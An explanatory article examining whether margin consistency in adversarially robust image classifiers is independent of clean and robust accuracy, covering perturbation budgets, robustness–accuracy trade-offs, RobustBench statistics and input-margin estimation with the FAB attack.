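# Is margin consistency independent of accuracy in adversarially robust classifiers?

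## Background: accuracy, robustness and margins

An adversarially robust classifier is a neural network that sorts images into classes and has been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. An attacker who knows an ordinary classifier's network can often make it put an image in a different class through a change too small for a person to notice. Robust training reduces the number of images on which this works, but some always remain. An attacker could therefore flip some of a deployed robust classifier's decisions, and its operator can't tell which ones from the predicted class. Attacking every incoming image would identify them, but few live systems have the computing power to do that.

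Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, proposed a test that needs much less computation and compares the network's two largest output scores. The test works to the extent that the network has a property they named margin consistency. Anyone choosing a classifier will want to know whether margin consistency rises with accuracy, falls with it, or is unrelated to it.

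### Perturbations and the two accuracies

A classifier with K classes turns an image x into K numbers, the logits, one for each class. Its decision ŷ(x) is the class with the largest logit. The image is a list of pixel values, which researchers usually rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that an attacker adds to x. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any pixel value, max |δᵢ|. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²), which also grows with the number of values that change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size under consideration.

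A robustness figure means little without the norm and the budget ε used to measure it. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the original 255 steps. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so changing them all by the full amount gives a change of ℓ2 size 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly, though the attacker may also concentrate the change on a few pixels.

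Clean accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model classifies correctly when they are unperturbed. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation of size up to ε.

The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

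min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct class, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack on a training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even the attacked image has a low loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside. The network then trains on the perturbed image in place of the original. This lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average drop of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points when robust models are compared with ordinary ones of matching or similar architecture.

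As in training, no one can try every perturbation when measuring robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, since a better one might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. Weak attacks have made many defences look better than they were. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and maximize different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the four succeeds.

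The variety mattered, since one of the models that Croce and Hein tested kept an accuracy of 89.48% under one version of PGD and 0.00% under the other. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 models, and the drop was larger than 10 points for 13 of them. However, the suite takes a lot of computation. With Croce and Hein's settings, an image that withstands every attack goes through 1,000 PGD steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries, as well as FAB.

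AutoAttack is also the standard attack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created to make robustness claims comparable (*RobustBench*, 2020). *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still lists it as the leaderboard's standard tool. RobustBench fixes the perturbation budget at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues exclude models that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust, such as those with random components. They offer many of the listed models for download, which has made it feasible to compare dozens of robust models.

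Bunzel counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. Those 98 average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so even that model misclassifies about 18 in every 100 test images under attack that it classifies correctly otherwise.

### Two margins

Robust accuracy describes a model on a whole test set and leaves open which images make up those 18. The quantity that settles the matter for a single image is the input margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision:

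d_in(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) }

An input x is vulnerable at ε when its input margin d_in(x) is at most ε. This definition does not depend on the correct class y, so a misclassified image may be vulnerable or not. Robust accuracy, however, counts only images that are both correctly classified and farther than ε from the decision boundary.

Computing the input margin exactly is infeasible for most networks in use. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosive growth in running time in the worst case. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, which gives it two states. For any fixed combination of states the whole network is linear and easy to analyse, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz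 and colleagues tested their method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They could still prove some properties of these networks because the search could skip many of the units. Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit for exact methods at about 100,000 activations. In practice, researchers estimate the input margin with an attack that searches for the nearest point where the decision changes. This estimate can be too large but never too small.

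The logit margin is the difference between the two largest logits. If i is the class that the model predicts for x, then

d_out(x) = f_i(x) − max over j ≠ i of f_j(x)

where f_j(x) is the logit of class j. One forward pass through the network, which the prediction requires anyway, yields all the logits, and a subtraction does the rest. This is why the paper's title has the words "for free" in it.

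Geometry gives a reason to expect the logit margin to track the input margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. A deep classifier converts the image into a vector of features h(x), then computes each logit as a weighted sum of them, f_j(x) = w_j · h(x) + b_j. The boundary between classes i and j is therefore flat in feature space, and the distance from h(x) to it is (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, the denominator is the same for every pair of classes, so the logit margin is proportional to the distance from h(x) to the nearest boundary. Real weight vectors are only roughly equidistant, but Ngnawé and colleagues found that replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space distance changed their results little.

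The logit margin can be misleading because the map from pixels to features is strongly non-linear. The map can stretch the surroundings of one image and compress those of another, so an image close to the boundary in pixel space can be far from it in feature space and have a large logit margin.

### Margin consistency and Kendall's τ

A model is margin-consistent when the two margins put all inputs in the same order. In the definition of Ngnawé and colleagues, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

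d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) if and only if d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

Margin consistency depends only on the order of the margins. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger but changes no decision or ranking. Real models differ in scale by about that much. To detect 95% of the vulnerable inputs at 8/255, one CIFAR-10 model in the paper needs a logit-margin threshold of 1.20 and another needs 11.04. Ngnawé and colleagues also proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some logit-margin threshold separates the vulnerable inputs from the rest without error.

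Trained networks satisfy this only approximately, so one needs a score for how close they come. Kendall's τ provides it by going through all pairs of inputs. A pair is concordant if the input with the larger input margin also has the larger logit margin, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in the absence of ties

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

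The score runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the orders are identical. Take four inputs, with input margins in units of 1/255:

| Input | Input margin | Logit margin | Logit margin, B and C swapped | Logit margin, A and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| τ | | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

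Four inputs make six pairs. With the original logit margins, all six are concordant, so τ = 6/6 = 1. Swapping the logit margins of B and C makes only that pair discordant, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Swapping those of A and D instead puts both inputs in the wrong order relative to each other and to B and C. Only the pair of B and C remains concordant, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

The swap of B and C also shows how an imperfect order affects detection. At ε = 8/255, A, B and C are vulnerable, and a threshold of 3 still catches all three without flagging D. At ε = 4/255, only A and B are vulnerable, but catching B requires a threshold of at least 3, which also flags C, a safe input. A discordant pair harms detection if ε falls between the input margins of its two members, but not otherwise. Because τ does not depend on ε, it is convenient for describing a model in general, but two models with the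 same τ can differ as detectors at a particular ε.

A test set of 10,000 images has about 50 million pairs. Without ties, the share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so τ = 0.75 means that the two margins give the same order for seven in eight pairs, and τ = 0 means that they do so for half the pairs, as expected by chance.

### Correlation within a model and across models

"Correlation" has two easily confused uses in this subject. Within one model, τ is a correlation across inputs that measures how well the logit margin stands in for the input margin. A correlation across models measures whether τ itself rises or falls with clean or robust accuracy, and each model contributes one data point, consisting of its τ and its accuracy.

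A strong correlation between logit margin and vulnerability within each model does not imply a correlation between τ and accuracy across models, or vice versa. Suppose that twenty models all had τ = 0.8 while their accuracies ranged from 50% to 90%. The logit margin would be a good guide to vulnerability in every model, but τ would be unrelated to accuracy. If τ instead ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and had a perfect positive correlation with accuracy, the logit margin would still be a poor guide in each model.

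Ngnawé and colleagues make one claim about inputs within a model and another about differences between models. The first is that the correlation is strong in nearly all the CIFAR models they examined, based on 10,000 test images per model. The second is that the strength of this correlation does not depend on robust accuracy, based on plots of 19 models for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. In their NeurIPS 2024 slides, they say instead that robustness does not imply margin consistency. A single robust model with a low τ would establish that. Independence is a much stronger claim, because it requires that a model's accuracy carry no information about its τ. It has to hold for both clean and robust accuracy before anyone can treat accuracy and ease of auditing as separate matters.

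## How clean accuracy and robust accuracy are related

Clean and robust accuracy depend on each other, so a property that varies with one will often vary with the other. The direction of the relationship depends on the models being compared. Making a given network more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, but among published robust models, those with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust.

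### What follows from the definitions

By definition, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the difference a name of its own:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy and clean error is 1 minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The equation holds exactly for every classifier, every set of inputs and every ε. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench it gives 24.7% = 6.4% + 18.3%, and for the average of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ it gives 46.6% = 12.5% + 34.1%. Most of the robust error therefore comes from images that these models get right when nobody attacks them. (The share of vulnerable inputs is at least as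 large as the boundary error, since misclassified images can be vulnerable too.)

Under the equation, the two accuracies can move in the same direction or in opposite directions. If clean error falls and boundary error stays the same, both accuracies rise by the same amount. If training reduces boundary error by ten percentage points but increases clean error by four, robust accuracy rises by six points and clean accuracy falls by four. The main dispute in the theory has been whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

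### The case for a forced trade-off

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which no classifier has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, cut into intervals of length ε, and the correct class alternates from each interval to the next. A classifier that follows this pattern has no clean error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that puts every point in the same class has no boundary, and its clean and robust errors are both 50%.

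*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a richer example that resembles what an image classifier does. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature provides almost no information about the class, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the average is centered three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features, since the strong one is right only 95% of the time.

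An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, and the classifier that averages them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so the attacker needs a budget of only 0.06. A change that small hardly affects the strong feature, which has size 1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ for p = 0.95. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%. When clean accuracy is 95%, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier attains it by using only the strong feature.

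The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. After the attack, 95% of inputs have a strong feature that points to the correct class and weak features that point to the wrong one. Each of them looks just like an unattacked input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, and such inputs make up 5% of the clean data. The classifier has to give both inputs the same answer, so if it is right on the attacked input, it is wrong on the clean one. Since the attacked inputs are 19 times as common, each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

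More data would not help here, because even a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly has to choose between clean and robust accuracy. On real images, though, the amount of data matters. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on small subsets of standard datasets, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added images, and on the full training sets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. They suggest that when data are scarce, the perturbed images act as useful extra examples.

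### Why real images may not force one

In both examples the classes touch or overlap. Neighbouring intervals on the line share an endpoint, and the normal distributions of the weak features cover the same range for both classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real images also touch or overlap. For every training image they found the closest training image of a different class in ℓ∞ distance, then did the same for every test image.

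| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance between images of different classes is larger than 2ε, after leaving out three SVHN training examples that were very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases. In CIFAR-10, the two closest images of different classes differ by 54 of the 255 steps in some pixel value, and changing both images by 8 steps closes at most 16 of those 54.

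For classes at least 2r apart, Yang and colleagues constructed a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and it picks the class with the lowest score. An image of class y scores 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each score by less than 1, so y's score stays below 1 and all others stay above it. On CIFAR-10, r would be about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

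This classifier is impractical because building it requires knowing every possible image of each class. The measurements also cover only finite samples, and two classes that are far apart in 60,000 images could be close in 60 billion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't establish perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. It does show that the benchmark images themselves don't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy at these perturbation budgets.

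They looked for the cause in training instead. Adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues' method and robust self-training produced the most robust networks of the methods they tried, and the outputs of these networks also changed most slowly around an image. But these networks did much better on training images than on test images, both with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for the last two methods and improved test accuracy both with and without an attack. At least some of the accuracy lost in making networks robust is therefore due to ordinary overfitting, which better training could reduce.

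Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They argued that even if a perfect classifier exists for some dataset, the best current networks may still rely on fragile features for their accuracy, and robust training would remove those features. Both positions are compatible with the fact that present networks lose accuracy when they are trained for robustness. They differ on whether that loss is permanent, and no theorem about a constructed distribution can settle that question for photographs.

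### The price compared with ordinary networks

To arrive at the average drop of 3.5 to 17.5 points, Bunzel subtracted the published clean accuracy of an ordinary network with a matching architecture from that of each robust model. The size of the gap depends on the dataset and norm:

| RobustBench list | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only | Mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust |
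|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) | 74.87% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) | 77.94% |

Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 models, but only 90 of these are exact. For the other 94, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network as a proxy because no accuracy had been published for the network itself. For example, the proxy for WideResNet-70-16, which robustness researchers often use, is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Using proxies makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-100 figure is doubtful. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a reported gap of 20.21 points, which implies that an ordinary network would reach 95.34%.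 That is exactly the value Bunzel uses for the same proxy on CIFAR-10, whereas the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Bunzel seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy in the CIFAR-100 calculation, so the 13.96-point gap from exact matches is safer, even though it is based on only ten models.

On the other hand, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models trained on additional data. If their ordinary counterparts did not, the comparison understates how much robust training reduces accuracy. The training recipes also differ, since the ordinary accuracies come from papers and code libraries rather than from new training runs. Still, all but two of the matched robust models are less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, and those two exceed theirs by 0.4 points or less.

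The relation is also negative among ordinary networks when robustness is measured by the size of the perturbation needed to fool them. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. One of its fitted curves puts the necessary ℓ∞ perturbation at about 0.046 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. This may be because a network that can tell similar dog breeds apart must react to small differences, which an attacker can introduce. Robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets does not show this relation, because ordinary networks all score close to zero.

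### Turning up robustness in one network

The cleanest way to see the trade-off is to hold the network and the data fixed and vary only how strongly the training favours robustness. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, has a setting for this. Its loss has one term for each part of the robust error:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on unperturbed images. The second penalises any difference between the output on an image and the output on its worst perturbation, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. A larger 1/λ gives this second term more weight. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 at ten values of 1/λ and tested it with 20 steps of PGD. Five of the ten show the pattern:

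| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 10.44% | 51.85% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 14.78% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

Clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy rises at every step, but the gain in robust accuracy gets steadily smaller relative to the loss in clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2 points. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

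The second term pulls the two outputs together even when the model misclassifies the image. This is a known weakness, which *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats. Boundary error counts only correctly classified images, so making a wrong answer more stable does not improve robust accuracy.

Changing the perturbation budget used in training similarly shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times, with budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. As the budget increased, clean accuracy fell from 95.09% to 93.09%, 91.11%, 88.51% and 84.07%. Robust accuracy at 8/255, again under 20 steps of PGD, rose from 0.00% to 20.50%, 28.68%, 36.57% and 43.10%.

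Their results also show that the sign of the correlation can depend on the test budget. Of the three networks trained with budgets of 2, 4 and 8/255, the one with the lowest clean accuracy has the highest robust accuracy at a test budget of 8/255. At a test budget of 2/255, their robust accuracies are 79.28%, 78.61% and 75.82%, so the network with the highest clean accuracy is also the most robust. Training against larger perturbations gave no benefit in that test. Any statement about how the two accuracies correlate therefore needs to include the test budget ε.

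### The positive correlation among published models

Ngnawé and colleagues list clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 for the 19 CIFAR-10 models in which they measured margin consistency. Across these models, the two accuracies have a correlation of +0.87, and a model with one more point of clean accuracy has on average 1.9 more points of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, but this limit doesn't explain the correlation, because the highest robust accuracy on the list (67.73%) is well below the lowest clean accuracy (79.69%). RobustBench as a whole shows the same tendency. In all four of Bunzel's lists, the mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust models is 2 to 8 points higher than that of the full list.

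The correlation between clean and robust accuracy changes sign between sets of models that differ in few respects and sets that differ in more. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collects the CIFAR-100 results of ten training methods, all for a ResNet-18. None of the papers reports the correlations below, which were calculated from the accuracies in their tables.

| Models compared | What differs between them | Number of models | Correlation of clean and robust accuracy |
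|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | trade-off weight | 10 | −0.92 |
| Hou and Liu, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | training budget | 5 | −0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | training method | 10 | −0.52 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, ResNet-18s they trained themselves, CIFAR-10 | loss function | 5 | −0.41 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, all ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | method, recipe and data | 8 | +0.68 |
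| Ngnawé and colleagues, all WideResNet-28-10s, CIFAR-10 | method, recipe and data | 6 | +0.82 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, all CIFAR-10 models | all of these and architecture | 19 | +0.87 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, all CIFAR-100 models | all of these and architecture | 13 | +0.90 |

Several of these sets contain very few models. A correlation of −0.52 across ten models is compatible with no correlation, and −0.41 across five is even weaker evidence. The two strong negative values are more trustworthy than their sample sizes alone would suggest, because they come from experiments designed to vary a single setting.

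For a given network, dataset and training recipe, the possible combinations of clean and robust accuracy form a curve, and a setting such as 1/λ moves the network along it. Clean and robust accuracy are negatively correlated along the curve. A larger network or more data shifts the whole curve so that both accuracies can rise, which produces a positive correlation. Published models differ greatly in network size and data but much less in their position on the curve. Few people submit a network with, for example, 91% clean and 27% robust accuracy to a robustness leaderboard, because most developers aim for high robust accuracy at the same budget of 8/255.

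Adding just two ordinary models to the 19 changes the correlation from +0.87 to −0.09. The two models, Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, have clean accuracies of 95.09% and 95.37% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The +0.87 correlation thus describes robust models that researchers chose to publish, and it does not predict what will happen to a network when someone trains it to be more robust.

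Clean accuracy accounts for about 76% of the variance in robust accuracy across the 19 models. This high correlation is mainly a problem for testing margin consistency, because it makes the influence of clean accuracy on τ hard to separate from that of robust accuracy.

### What raises both accuracies

The models that no other model beats on both clean and robust accuracy form a frontier. A trade-off weight lets a developer choose a point on it. Other changes move the frontier outward, and the simplest is using a larger network. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a ResNet-18 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.49% and 50.96%. Both accuracies rose by more than four points with the same data and training method, which is good evidence that size itself matters. On CIFAR-100,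 switching to the larger network added 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.3 points of robust accuracy.

Additional training data probably helps more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) adds images from a generative model to the training set. Its WideResNet-28-10, which is in Ngnawé and colleagues' list, has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, about 5 and 16 points higher than Wang and colleagues' network of the same architecture. The two training recipes also differ in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole improvement. A benefit from data would be consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that robust networks overfit. TRADES could easily use additional images, even unlabelled ones, because the robustness term in its loss contains no labels.

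But additional data cannot be the only cause of the positive correlation. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 models in Bunzel's list used no additional data, and the ten most robust are still almost 5 points more accurate than the average. Differences in architecture are a more likely explanation there.

The training method affects clean and robust accuracy even when model size is fixed. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and obtained 81.85% clean and 36.91% robust accuracy. Another ResNet-18 they list, trained with a 2021 method by Addepalli and colleagues, has 80.24% clean and 51.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is less than 2 points lower, while its robust accuracy is about 14 points higher. This is a far better trade-off than TRADES offers at high values of its trade-off parameter.

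Another approach is to use separate networks for clean and robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, combines the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one through a non-linear function, without further training. In Bunzel's comparison it is the most accurate of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞, at 95.23%, but this is 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. Running two networks takes more computation. The combined output is also no longer a simple weighted sum of one network's features, so the geometric reason for trusting the logit margin does not automatically apply.

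Wang and colleagues based their own method on an experiment with images near the decision boundary, which they defined as correctly classified training images that an attack can cause the network to misclassify with a budget of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual one. Reducing the perturbation on these images during training, to 0.8/255 or to zero, barely changed the final robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and reducing it to 0.8/255 improved clean accuracy. When they reduced the perturbation on all the other images instead, robust accuracy dropped sharply. They concluded that the network learns little from full-strength attacks on images near the boundary, and that these attacks only make the boundary more complicated.

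The method that follows from this, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training, uses a weaker, fixed perturbation for images near the boundary. It also adds a loss term based on two altered versions of an image, such as a flipped one and a cropped one. The method attacks both versions and blends the attacked images, then trains the network so that its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked versions. This is meant to make the network's internal features change in step with the input.

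The gains are real but small. These are averages of three runs on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Network and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18, Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Robust Alignment | 87.54% | 51.76% |

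On the larger network, the difference in clean accuracy is well within the variation between runs. A second version of the method, with a different loss function, does better against several attacks but has only 79.70% clean accuracy on the ResNet-18, so using it also involves choosing a balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Hou and Liu instead built a network that lets the operator adjust the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy after training. Their Threat Conditional Network takes the expected perturbation budget as a second input. A small additional network converts this number into a scaling factor and a shift for each channel of the main network's features. During training, the budget varies at random, with extra weight on zero. The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6%.

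Hou and Liu report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but no single setting of the network achieves both. When the network is set for no attack, its clean accuracy is 93.85% and its robust accuracy is 11.68%. When it is set for an attack of 8/255, its clean accuracy is 87.44% and its robust accuracy is 45.16%. An operator who doesn't know which inputs an attacker has altered has to pick one setting, and Hou and Liu list the need to know the threat level as a limitation.

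The fair comparison is therefore at the fixed setting of 8/255, where the network still has higher clean and robust accuracy (87.44% and 45.16%) than ordinary adversarial training (84.07% and 43.10%). A normal ResNet-18 trained on a random mixture of budgets had about the same clean accuracy, 87.59%, but only 39.21% robust accuracy. The advantage does not extend to Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Even with the setting matched to the attack, the conditional ResNet-18 had 34.01% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 36.76% for adversarial training at that budget.

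All of Hou and Liu's figures here come from 20 steps of PGD, so they are not comparable with AutoAttack results. For the same baseline, adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu report 43.10% robust accuracy, while Wang and colleagues report 50.34% under 100 steps of PGD, which should be the harder test. Wang and colleagues kept the most robust checkpoint from each run, which may explain part of the difference. This seven-point gap is larger than either paper's improvement over its own baseline, so neither improvement is established until someone tests both methods with the same training recipe and the same attack.

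## Measuring margin consistency in one model

Most of the work in computing τ for a model is measuring the input margins, because every test image needs its own attack. Most of the possible errors also arise in this step.

### Estimating the input margins

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins with the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which Croce and Hein (2019) designed in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* to find the nearest point at which a model's decision changes. A single FAB run gives a distance that can be compared with any perturbation budget ε, whereas PGD looks for any successful perturbation within a fixed ε and has to be run again for each new value.

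FAB treats the network as if it were linear around the current point x. If c is the class that the model predicts for the original image, the ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary with another class l is then roughly

|f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₁

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the rate at which that gap closes when every pixel value moves by the same small amount in whichever direction closes it fastest. FAB picks the class with the smallest distance and projects both the current point and the original image onto that class's approximate boundary. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, pushed about 5% further so that it is more likely to cross the real boundary. On CIFAR-10, the original image's projection gets a weight of at most 10%, which is enough to keep the search from drifting to a distant part of the boundary.

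Whenever the decision changes, FAB records the distance if it is the smallest so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there, reaching closer and closer points on the boundary. A short final search along the line between the best point and the original image removes most of the remaining excess distance. Restarting from random points near the image often finds a closer boundary point. In Croce and Hein's experiments, FAB with 10 restarts took 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At that speed, the full test set of 10,000 images takes a little over three hours, and 100 restarts take ten times as long.

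Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB with no limit on the size of the perturbation, so that even images far from the boundary received a distance. Croce and Hein describe the attack only for correctly classified images. For misclassified images, the search has to start from the predicted class rather than the correct one. Otherwise, the attack would count as successful before it changed the image, and every misclassified image would get an input margin of zero.

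The attack also suits this purpose because, as Croce and Hein proved, multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive constant does not change FAB's result. Logit scales differ by a factor of about ten between these models, so an attack without this property could be accurate on only some of them.

### The check against AutoAttack

Robust accuracy can be estimated as the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose estimated margin is larger than ε. Ngnawé and colleagues compared this estimate at ε = 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The mean absolute difference was 1.3 percentage points across the CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 points across the CIFAR-100 models.

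These differences are small, but the check covers only one distance. Two images with true margins of 2/255 and 5/255 both count as vulnerable at 8/255 even if FAB ranks them in the wrong order, so the check could miss large ranking errors among the vulnerable images. Repeating the comparison at several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12/255, would make it much more informative, though it would still exclude misclassified images. AutoAttack also contains a version of FAB, so the two figures are not fully independent.

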